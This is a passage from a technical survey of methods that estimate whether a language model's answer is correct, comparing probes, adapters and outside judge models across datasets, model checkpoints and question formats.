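Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's AUROC from the probe's and treat the remainder as a measure of the model's self-awareness. On ParaRel, the remainder is 0.06 with familiar subjects and 0.13 with new ones. But AUROCs are not additive, so the remainder can be small even when the signal is strong. In the geography and chemistry example, subtracting the topic-only score from the combined score leaves 0.10, although the answer signal alone ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly.

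A classifier can also predict fairly well whether an answer is right just by checking for a recent year in the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3 1.7B answered 62 percent of questions about well-known older facts correctly, 33 percent about obscure older facts, and 19 percent about events after its training data ended. The study therefore compared its probe with the best of four classifiers, which used, respectively, the question's words, its subject, its category (well-known, obscure or recent), and simple features such as its length.

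As the previous section noted, the probe hardly improved on that baseline, gaining 3 percentage points at most. But that result is for one model. On balanced samples from two other datasets, the gains were much larger for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Model | Gain on PopQA | Gain on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.4 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.8 points | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |
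| Llama 3.2 3B, without refusals | 20.8 points | 17.7 points |

Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3 4B is larger than the Llama model. Refusals explain only a little of it. The study suggests that part of Llama's later training, which taught it to decline questions it tended to get wrong, made the information easier to read. Even Llama's large gain comes from a state computed before the answer, so it is evidence about which questions the model can answer, not about whether a given answer is right.

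### Swapping the answers during training

To test whether a trained estimator uses the answer, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answer in each training example with a wrong option but kept the question and the original grade. If the model had correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, for instance, the altered example might show "Sydney" and still be labelled "right". An estimator trained on this data can learn which questions the model tends to get right, but not how answers relate to grades.

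They compare the shortcut to predicting a friend's mistakes in foreign languages. Someone who speaks only English could recognise each language by its sound and look up how often the friend makes mistakes in it, without understanding a word.

LoRA + Prompt did much worse with the swapped answers, only about as well as a probe trained on the real answers. With the real answers, it must therefore use the answer as well as the question. But it still worked surprisingly well with the swapped answers, so a good part of its performance came from the question.

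This does not prove that the probe used only the question, because two estimators can reach the same score using different information. However, there is some further evidence from free-text MMLU, where classifiers on general-purpose text embeddings did about as well as the probe, so the probe gained little from using the target model's hidden states. That probe used only the last layer, and the result may not hold for better probes.

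Swapping may also make the question look less informative than it is, because the estimator trains only on wrong answers and may predict less accurately when given real answers at test time. Retraining the same estimator with the answer deleted avoids this.

### Comparing two answers to the same question

The most direct test samples several answers to each question, pairs every right answer with every wrong answer to the same question, and measures how often the estimator scores the right one higher. An estimator that uses only the question gets 50 percent.

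*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows why this separation is needed. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. On a first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758. Token probabilities reached only 0.515, but proof depth and prompt length alone reached 0.686 on the same answers.

Kirin then collected 1,164 harder puzzles and fixed the analysis in advance. The new baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about each puzzle, such as its length, its proof depth and the number of rules. (One of the six was which option was correct, which nobody would know in practice.)

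| Estimator | AUROC, different questions | Right answer preferred, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and puzzle features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

The probe did as well as the baseline across questions and clearly better within them. Its within-question score of 74 percent comes from only 73 pairs, with a 95 percent interval from 64 to 83 percent, but it also reached 71 percent on a larger set of 237 pairs. That set included the training questions, each scored by a probe that had not trained on it.

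A probe that can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question may not be judging the reasoning. In 78 percent of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76 percent of those pairs, but in only 52 percent of the others. It seems to have detected that the model was about to answer too quickly. A simple classifier on the words of the same 48 tokens also scored 75 percent on the 73 pairs, so the information was available in the text itself.

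The result has not carried over to other settings. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53 percent of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57 percent of 102 pairs on a related model. Both intervals include 50 percent.

Probes that read a finished answer can use information about the answer as well as the question. Orgad and colleagues' probe often picked the right answer out of 30 samples, which it could not have done by estimating only the question's difficulty.

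### Controls to run

The full estimator can be compared with two question-only baselines. The first is the same kind of estimator, trained on the same labels but with the answer removed from its input. The second is a classifier trained on the question's words or text embedding, together with any known features such as subject, source dataset, answer format and date. If the full estimator barely beats the better baseline, it is mostly predicting difficulty.

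A length baseline uses two classifiers, one trained on the length of the question alone and one trained on the lengths of both the question and the answer. It also measures how often the longer of two answers to the same question is the right one, because length can still distinguish answers when the difficulty of the question is the same.

**Pairs within a question.** This needs questions with both right and wrong answers. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that k samples include at least one of each is

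1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate | 4 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 34% | 65% |
| 99% | 4% | 10% |

Within-question comparisons for strong models on easy benchmarks therefore require many questions and many samples per question. A question with five right and five wrong answers produces 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, while a question with nine right and one wrong produces only nine. Averaging the score within each question, and then across questions, keeps a few questions from dominating the result.

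Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question leaves out questions the model consistently gets wrong, because the model gives no right answer to compare with the wrong ones. To include these errors, developers can sort the test questions by the question-only baseline's score, divide them into about ten groups, and compute the full estimator's AUROC within each group. The right and wrong answers in each group then come from questions of similar predicted difficulty.

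One can also remove the shortcut from the training data, as Bhandari and colleagues did by adding "True" or "False" to each answer.

### When an estimate of difficulty is enough

Some decisions come before there is an answer to judge. One is routing, which means choosing the model that will answer each question. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) has the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 read the question, with one linear probe per candidate model to predict success and another to predict cost. The program then picks the model with the highest value of

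V · p − c

where V is the value of a right answer, p the predicted chance of success and c the predicted cost. Suppose a small model has a 0.6 chance of success and costs 1 cent, while a large one has a 0.9 chance and costs 5 cents. If a right answer is worth 10 cents, the small model wins by 5 to 4. If it is worth 20 cents, the large one wins by 13 to 11.

Lugoloobi and colleagues used a similar rule with one probe for each of five options, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the router matched the 92 percent accuracy of the best option at about 70 percent lower cost. On AIME 2025, it matched the best option's accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, it sent most questions to one cheap model that was as accurate as the expensive ones, so the per-question estimates added little.

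Routing depends on how the candidate models' chances of success differ on a question. If a hard question lowers every model's chance by the same amount, the best choice doesn't change. A router therefore needs a separate estimate for each model.

A question-only estimate can also help decide whether to search for sources before answering, how many samples to draw, or which kinds of questions to send to a person. In the geography and chemistry example, refusing all chemistry questions would raise the accuracy of the answers given from 60 to 90 percent. But it would discard every correct chemistry answer and keep every geography mistake.

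A score based only on a question's difficulty is the same for every answer to that question, so it can't help choose among them. It also doesn't help in deciding whether a revised answer is better than the first draft, or in finding the occasional mistake on a subject the model usually gets right. For these uses, a predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers to the same question matters more than its overall AUROC.

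## Choosing which model should do the judging

A probe or an adapter needs a language model, called the judge, to process the question and the answer. The judge can be the target model itself, a stronger model, or a single model that assesses the answers of many others.

The best choice of judge depends on whether a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack, which researchers call privileged knowledge. If a model's hidden states differ between recalling a fact and guessing it, the model has an advantage in judging its own answers, because no other model can get that information from the text. Without this advantage, the best judge is the model that knows most about the subject. An outside judge can also score answers from models whose hidden states are unavailable.

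### The dispute over self-knowledge

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues linked the ability to predict success to self-knowledge, partly because models A and B, from the previous section, both had a slightly higher P(IK) on their own successes. They also fine-tuned both models on both sets of grades. Model B predicted B's success better than model A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two predicted A's success equally well (0.863).

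Kapoor and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2024, that estimates of whether an answer is right are probably not specific to one model. In their tests, Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did, and text embeddings did about as well as their probe. The Mistral result doesn't rule out self-knowledge, though, because Mistral 7B was the stronger model and could have recognised more of Llama's mistakes for that reason alone.

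Xiao and colleagues trained adapters on two larger models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, so that each could judge its own MMLU answers and the other's. In one version of the test, the judge had only the question and predicted whether the target model would get it right. The table gives AUROC.

| Target model | Judge's input | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
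| Llama 3 70B | Question | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Question and answer | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Question and answer | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better judge every time, even of Llama's answers. It also gets more MMLU questions right, 83.5 percent compared with Llama's 78.3 percent. Xiao and colleagues concluded that a judge's strength matters more than whether it is judging its own answers.

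They found the same without any training, when five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters judged their own and each other's answers. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of all five, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84. Gemma 3 4B scored only 0.59 on its own answers, while Qwen3 8B scored 0.82 on them.

### Removing the effect of the judge's strength

These scores combine the judge's general strength with any advantage it has in judging itself. Averaging over both directions separates the two. Let "B on A" be the AUROC of model B when it judges model A. Then

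self-advantage = ½ · [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

If one model is better at judging every model's answers, that advantage raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels out. For Qwen and Llama, given only the question, the result is ½ · [(0.763 − 0.732) + (0.747 − 0.753)], or about 0.013. The table applies this formula to the two teams' published AUROCs.

| Pair of models | Judge's input | Self-advantage |
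|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' A and B | Question | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B | Question | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B | Question | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B | Question and answer | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | −0.014 |

Models were slightly better at predicting their own success from the question, but slightly worse at judging their own finished answers. Each AUROC in Xiao and colleagues' tests has a sampling error of about 0.01, so no single value is strong evidence, and six comparisons are too few for a firm conclusion.

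Still, the pattern makes sense. Before a model answers, signs in its own hidden states that it has failed to recall a fact could help predict whether the answer will be right. Once the answer is visible, the judge can compare it with its own knowledge of the subject. A model that has just got a fact wrong is poorly placed to detect the error, but a different model has different gaps in its knowledge and may catch it. Kadavath and colleagues also observed that models tend to judge their own answers plausible.

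### Questions on which models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier tests could have hidden real privileged knowledge. They used Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, so the probes predicted success before the model answered. To predict Llama's success, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on the states that Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model produced for the same questions.

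On full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage in predicting whether its answers were right. Gemma's own states beat the alternatives by about 0.02 on factual questions. But Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

Results on full test sets are hard to interpret because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In this study, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions. Suppose models A and B are each right half the time and agree on 80 percent of questions. A probe that perfectly predicted B's success from B's hidden states would then predict A's success with an AUROC of 0.80, without any information about A.

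Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then predict one model's success by inverting the other's. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its success better than any other model's did. When the team repeated the test with Qwen3 32B as a fourth model, the advantage, averaged over layers, was 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA and was statistically significant for all four models. On Mintaka, a third factual set, it was significant only for Llama.

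Ashuach and colleagues found no such advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, and grew towards the end of the model. They suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which other models can represent just as well.

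This is the best evidence that models have some privileged knowledge about correctness, but the test makes outside probes look worse than they are. A perfect probe for B's success in the example above would score 0 on these questions, because A is wrong whenever B is right. So part of the measured gap may come from information about B lowering the outside probe's score.

The advantage is also small in absolute terms. At the best layers, Gemma's lead on TriviaQA was 0.081, which Ashuach and colleagues report as 15.5 percent of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. That gap must be about 0.52 (0.081/0.155), so the outside probe scored about 0.48 and the probe on Gemma's own hidden states about 0.56. Even Gemma's own probe was only a little better than guessing on these questions.

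The full test set is a better guide to choosing a judge than the questions on which two models disagree, because users also ask questions on which the models agree. The results on disagreements suggest that the target model's hidden states are worth adding to an estimator for factual questions, but they don't suggest that hidden states can make up for a judge that knows much less.

There is also evidence that models have privileged knowledge about their own behaviour, which doesn't require information about whether their answers are true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps predict how the model will behave. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. This held for every family tested, including Gemma 3, the only one without reasoning models.

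### One judge for many models

If the judge's knowledge matters most, one judge can assess answers from several target models. Xiao and colleagues trained such a judge, an adapter on Qwen3 8B, using answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its prompt includes the name of the model that wrote each answer. The table compares its AUROC on MMLU with that of their single-model adapters, which also run on Qwen3 8B.

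| Target model | Trained on the target's answers | Trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not one of the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 32B (not one of the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The shared adapter did better even when Qwen3 8B judged its own answers. It also worked on two models whose answers it had never trained on, so developers may not need to grade thousands of new answers each time they add a target model.

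The shared adapter was trained on eight times as many grades, so its gain may come partly from the extra data. This doesn't matter to a team that already has graded answers from several models. A team that has to pay for every grade would want to know whether it could do better by grading the same number of answers from the target model alone, to a wider range of questions. The study did not test this.

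Most of what the adapter learned was not specific to any one model. Xiao and colleagues trained a version on only the question and the letter of the chosen option, so that writing style could not reveal which model had answered. When they also removed the model's name, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the 0.810 of an adapter trained on one model's answers in the same format. Adding the letter to the question raised the shared adapter's accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 4 points for an adapter trained on one model. This suggests that the shared adapter had become better at using Qwen's knowledge to check answers.

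A judge much weaker than the target model adds little. When Gemma 3 4B judged Gemma 3 27B's answers, it classified 79.4 percent of them correctly, compared with about 78.8 percent for calling every answer right. The 27B model classified 83.1 percent of the 4B model's answers correctly, while the 4B model classified only 68.7 percent of its own answers correctly.

### Probes that read another model's text

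The judge does not need an adapter. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used a frozen model, which they call the observer, to read text written by other models, then trained a linear probe on the observer's hidden states. This works even if the model that wrote the text is available only through a commercial interface, because the observer's only input is the text.

Their task was to detect whether a response contained anything its source documents did not support. They trained on 15,090 responses that human annotators had checked for unsupported passages. The responses came from six models, including GPT-4. The observer read the documents, the question and the response without generating any text. The probe used a middle layer's hidden states, averaged over the response. Averaging suits this task because an unsupported claim can occur anywhere in a response.

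Predictions from the hidden states of observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters had an AUROC between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same observers directly whether anything was unsupported gave only 0.418 to 0.728, though the team tried just one prompt and did not adapt it to each model. The hidden states therefore contained much more usable information than the replies to that prompt.

The overall AUROC somewhat overstates how well the probe detects unsupported content. Such content appeared in 9 percent of GPT-4's responses and 56 percent of Mistral 7B's, so a probe can score better by recognising which kind of model wrote a response. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's responses separately, the probe on the 14-billion-parameter observer had an average AUROC of 0.857, and 0.811 on GPT-4's responses. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data made little difference.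 The intervals do not rule out a loss of about 0.02 on a new model, although all six models date from 2023.

Checking a response against supplied documents is easier for an outside judge than checking a fact from memory, because all the evidence is in the text. A response can match its documents and still be wrong if the documents are wrong. The study did not include probes on the writing models' own hidden states, so it does not show how much less accurate an outside judge is than such probes.

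An observer's probe keeps working when the target model changes, but not when the observer does. Even loading the observer at a different numerical precision than in training lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

### When the target model changes

Developers often update a model after training an estimator for it. Wang and colleagues' comparison of adapters with self-consistency also shows the effect of such updates, because it used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its training. For the two Olmo 3 models, the early checkpoints came from the first 30 percent of pretraining, and the later ones, used for testing, came from 40 to 100 percent.

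A later checkpoint gets most of the same questions right and wrong as an earlier one, so an estimator can perform well even if it misses what changed. Wang and colleagues therefore built contrast sets, each of questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another incorrectly. A score that depends only on the question is useless on these sets because it is the same for both checkpoints.

Confidences have to be adjusted for this test. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80 percent chance of being right on every question. Among the questions that exactly one of them gets right, each has only a 50 percent chance. If the confidences are p₁ and p₂, the first checkpoint's adjusted confidence is

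p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

With confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, this gives 0.36/0.42, or 0.86, for the first checkpoint and 0.14 for the second.

The table gives AUROC on the contrast sets. The baseline ignores the question and the answer, and simply gives later checkpoints higher confidence.

| Model and questions | Baseline | Self-consistency | Adapter, early checkpoints | Adapter, later checkpoints |
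|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.783 | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.840 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.712 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.827 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.633 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.735 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.653 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 |

Adapters trained on the later checkpoints did best every time. They beat self-consistency by 0.017 to 0.114, although the two scored almost the same on the full test sets. Self-consistency needs no retraining after an update, but it missed some of the changes that a newly trained adapter detected.

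The baseline's scores show that much of the AUROC can come from later checkpoints usually being right. Wang and colleagues removed this effect by weighting equally the questions a model had learned to answer and those it had started getting wrong. On that measure, self-consistency gave the right answer the higher confidence 63 to 68 percent of the time, adapters from early checkpoints 61 to 74 percent, and adapters from later checkpoints 67 to 75 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and even the best method was wrong on at least a quarter of these questions.

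#### What a full test set can miss

Two further tests on TriviaQA show that a full test set can mislead after an update. The first reused an old checkpoint's confidence in its own answer as the confidence in the new checkpoint's answer, without reading the new answer. With adapter-based confidences, this still gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 on the full test sets, but 0.5, the same as guessing, on the contrast sets.

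In the second, the old checkpoint kept its adapter and judged the new checkpoint's answers. On the full test set, this did nearly as well as moving the adapter to the new checkpoint for Olmo 3 7B (0.869 against 0.880) and Olmo 3 32B (0.858 against 0.860), and better for Marin (0.866 against 0.834). A transferred adapter therefore does not reliably use what the updated model has learned.

Wang and colleagues also tested an outside judge, the shared adapter that Xiao and colleagues had trained on TriviaQA answers. On the contrast sets for Olmo 3 7B, it did as well as the adapters trained on the later checkpoints. It fell well behind on Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B, where the judge's underlying model, Qwen3 8B, more often got the contrast questions wrong itself. Wang and colleagues concluded that a fixed outside judge cannot keep up with a target model that keeps improving.

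Xiao and colleagues' good result on Qwen3 32B is consistent with this, because both adapters in that comparison ran on Qwen3 8B and so had the same limited knowledge. However, the outside judge in Wang and colleagues' test had never trained on answers from Marin or Olmo, while the competing adapters had. Retraining it on those answers, or using a stronger judge, might narrow the gap.

#### Why early adapters transfer better than late ones

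As the section on adapters mentioned, transfer on Olmo 3 7B worked much better from earlier to later checkpoints than from later to earlier ones. The table gives AUROC on the full TriviaQA test set, including the early adapter's score on its own checkpoint.

| Adapter trained at | Tested at 10% of pretraining | Tested at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pretraining | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| 100% of pretraining | 0.671 | 0.885 |

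The two adapters perform almost equally well on the finished model but very differently on the early one, so they must be using different information. Wang and colleagues suggest that features a model develops early in training tend to persist. An adapter trained on the early model can use only those features, which are still present in the finished model, while one trained on the finished model can also use features that developed later.

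However, good results on the current version of a model are weak evidence of how well an adapter will do on the next. In another experiment, one adapter was trained on two checkpoints at once, with correct labels for the earlier checkpoint and random labels for the later one. The adapter usually became useless on the later checkpoint but worked as well as before on the earlier one.

Training on several checkpoints with correct labels helped. For Marin 8B on TriviaQA, an adapter trained on more than one early checkpoint scored 0.834 on later checkpoints, compared with 0.783 for an adapter trained on a single one. The gains for the Olmo models were only 0.004 and 0.011.

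*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker forward transfer for adapters. The study also used Olmo 3 7B, but predicted success from the question alone on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. An adapter trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps had an average AUROC of 0.674 on that checkpoint and 0.568 on the last one. For a small network that read the frozen hidden states of every layer, the average fell only from 0.764 to 0.751.

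Wang and colleagues' adapter kept working even though Olmo's weights changed greatly between 10 and 100 percent of pretraining. Changing weights therefore can't fully explain why an adapter becomes obsolete, as Liu and colleagues argue when they say that its corrections fit particular weights. A likelier cause is the way each adapter produces its output. Liu and colleagues trained a new output layer along with their adapter, whereas Wang and colleagues used the model's existing token scores, which they had found to be crucial for forward transfer in early experiments. The two teams also used different tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

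#### After an update

All these results come from successive checkpoints of one training run. A commercial update may retrain the model as an assistant or replace it with a different one. If the new model's weight matrices have different dimensions, the old adapter will not fit.

The safest course is to have the new version answer questions that the old version has already answered, grade the new answers, and look separately at the questions where the grade changed. If the grade changes on one question in ten, 1,000 questions give about 100 such cases. If an estimator gives the right answer higher confidence in 67 of them, the 95 percent interval for its success rate is roughly 58 to 76 percent. That interval shows that the estimator beats guessing, but it is too wide to distinguish two similar adapters.

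If the old adapter does poorly on these questions, developers can train a new one on graded answers from both versions of the model. They should keep the old adapter in case they have to return to the old model, since an adapter trained on the new version may work badly with it.

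## Moving to new subjects, formats and tasks

An estimator can also fail when the models stay the same but the questions change. Users may ask about a subject missing from the training set, want a free-text answer when training used multiple choice, request a different kind of task such as writing a program, or ask a question that has no answer. Any of these changes can worsen the estimator's ranking of answers, its calibration, or both. A small set of newly graded answers can correct the calibration but not the ranking.

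When the new questions are harder, a probe can lose calibration and still rank answers as well as before. Suppose it detects a feature that occurs in 60 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time in training, an answer with the feature is right with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. On harder questions, where the model is right 10 percent of the time, the feature may occur at the same rates in right and wrong answers, which keeps the AUROC at 0.70. But an answer with the feature is now right with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 0.25, and the probe still outputs 0.75. Ranking fails when the feature is no longer more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

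### Tests of adapters on new questions

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues tested their estimators on all four kinds of change.

**New subjects.** A classifier sorted the training questions into MMLU's four broad groups and put almost none in the social sciences, which include economics and government. LoRA + Prompt still did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on the rest. This was a fairly easy test, because the 16 training datasets included common-sense and reading questions that require similar knowledge.

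Estimators transferred less well from multiple-choice answers to free-text answers than in the other direction. LoRA + Prompt trained on multiple choice still worked on free-text answers, where it beat a probe trained on that format. The probe trained on multiple choice transferred poorly, probably because it read only the last layer.

The SelfAware dataset mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones. LoRA + Prompt stayed calibrated on the answerable questions and gave the unanswerable ones lower probabilities than the untrained yes-or-no judgement did. Those probabilities may still be too high, because any definite answer to an unanswerable question is wrong and should get an estimate close to 0. AUROC can't measure this on unanswerable questions alone if there are no right answers to rank against the wrong ones. A more useful figure is the share of these answers that still pass the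 threshold for being shown to a user. The grader also needs an instruction to accept replies that correctly say the question has no answer.

The training data contained no programming, so Kapoor and colleagues used 62 easy programming problems to test a new kind of task. They counted a program as right if it passed all its tests. The number of right answers in the table is calculated from the published accuracy.

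| Target model | Right answers | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt | ECE, untrained | ECE, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

Training improved the ranking for all three models but worsened calibration for two. Llama's AUROC depends on only two right answers. Its standard error is about 0.19 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, compared with 0.06 and 0.09 for the Mistral models, so only the Mistral results are useful evidence.

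Calibration errors like these are expected when accuracy falls. Llama solved 3 percent of the problems, so if the estimates were too high throughout, an ECE of 0.464 means they averaged around 0.5. Kapoor and colleagues had scaled the probabilities on questions from the original mixture, which the models answered correctly much more often.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated part of this work with newer models. They trained on the same mixture of datasets and tested on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro. The table compares their classifier, which measures how easily changes to the hidden state alter the model's choice of words, with an adapter trained by Kapoor and colleagues' method. The figures are averages over four models on multiple-choice questions.

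| Estimator | AUROC, MMLU | AUROC, MMLU-Pro | ECE, MMLU | ECE, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation classifier | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Adapter | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.191 | 0.244 |

Here the harder questions hurt the classifier's ranking but not its calibration, the opposite of what happened with programming. The adapter did badly on both tests, so the change of dataset explains little of its poor result. On free-text MMLU, the adapter ranked answers slightly better than the classifier for two of the four models. Its failure may therefore be due more to this training run or to multiple choice than to adapters in general.

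### Carrying a probe from one dataset to another

An estimator trained on 16 datasets learns from many kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, training linear probes on one dataset and testing them on each of nine others. The ten datasets included trivia, mathematics, film roles, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews.

Most of the AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal of correctness, because a measure that needs no training did about as well or better in most cases. That measure is the lowest logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) among the exact answer's tokens. The probes clearly beat it mainly when the training and test datasets called for similar skills, such as recalling facts (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film roles) or common-sense reasoning. One exception, which Orgad and colleagues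 could not explain, was that a probe trained on trivia transferred to mathematics, but not the reverse.

Two choices in the experiment made transfer look better than it was. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on the dataset used for testing, which a developer facing new questions can't do. They also replaced every AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, so a probe that ranked answers backwards, at 0.35, counted as 0.65, even though a user would not know to reverse the scores. Under this rule, pure guessing averages about 0.52 instead of 0.5 if the standard error is 0.03. Since both choices favour transfer, they strengthen the conclusion that little transfer occurred between different skills.

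Newer models give a similar picture. In tests by Ostmeier and colleagues on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, a probe on last-layer hidden states averaged 0.868 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.739 on others. Their average of attention spread, which needs no labels, reached 0.736. (The paper also gives the hidden-state probe's loss as 0.299, which doesn't match these averages.)

Probes and adapters can transfer much better between sets of short factual questions. Xiao and colleagues' MMLU adapter did so on TriviaQA, as did Xi and colleagues' middle-layer probe on other short factual questions.

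#### A detector that recognised the task

A mixture of datasets can hide a failure to transfer, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) showed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They studied detectors that flag content not supported by a response's source documents. This is a different target from wrong answers, but the same problem can affect correctness estimators. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, combines answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text.

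A leading detector called ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.732 on Llama 2 7B's responses to all three tasks together. Within the tasks, it scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Dubanowska and colleagues then tried a rule that called every data-to-text response faulty and every other response sound. It scored 0.712, ahead of Azaria and Mitchell's probe at 0.704. The rule works because data-to-text supplied 54 percent of the faulty responses in the test set but only 12 percent of the sound ones:

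AUROC = ½ · (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) = 0.712

A probe can easily learn this rule. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe on the last hidden state identified these prompts perfectly.

When Dubanowska and colleagues moved their detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about passages, the score of a logistic regression on hidden states fell from 0.795 to 0.514. The other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Methods without trained weights can have the same problem if their settings were tuned. ReDeEP scored 0.62 on a third dataset with settings chosen for that dataset, but 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

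### The same statement in different words

Rewording a statement can weaken the signal itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reversing the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, using more than 2,000 probes.

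Linear and neural-network probes on Llama 3.1 8B, and P(True), had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements in their original wording. The scores fell as the statements became less likely under the model, measured by perplexity. Translation also lowered the scores, even though it did not raise perplexity. When Haller and colleagues kept only MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, the scores still fell about as steeply, so the signal can be fragile even when the model correctly answers a question in its usual wording.

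Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version of the text, so their results show that even a probe trained on the new wording has less information to use. This problem is harder to fix with more labels than an old probe's failure on new wording, which their results don't show.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements. When Haller and colleagues trained neural-network probes on negated statements, the probes did as well as on the originals. The hidden states still separated true statements from false ones, but the earlier probes had learned a rule that didn't apply to sentences with "not".

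These experiments used supplied statements, and few users write in Yoda-style word order. A model that misinterprets a garbled question may also give a different answer, and the estimator then has to score that new answer. The graded examples should therefore include ordinary typos and every language the product supports.

### Labels that the answer alone can't predict

If probes fail on new datasets because they have learned cues such as answer length, changing the labels may help. In November 2026 Bhandari and colleagues tested one such change on three small models.

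As described earlier, they added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word agreed with the grade. The four combinations of grade and added word are equally common in training, so the probe can't predict agreement better than chance from the question and answer alone or from the added word alone. For a new answer, a program can add "True" and read the probe's output as the estimated probability that the answer is right.

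Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks on TriviaQA and chose the layer using TriviaQA validation questions. They then tested the same layer on PopQA and on HaluEval without its supporting passages. For comparison, they trained networks of the same kind with ordinary right-or-wrong labels. The table gives AUROC.

| Target model | Test questions | Four-case labels | Ordinary labels |
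|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.769 |
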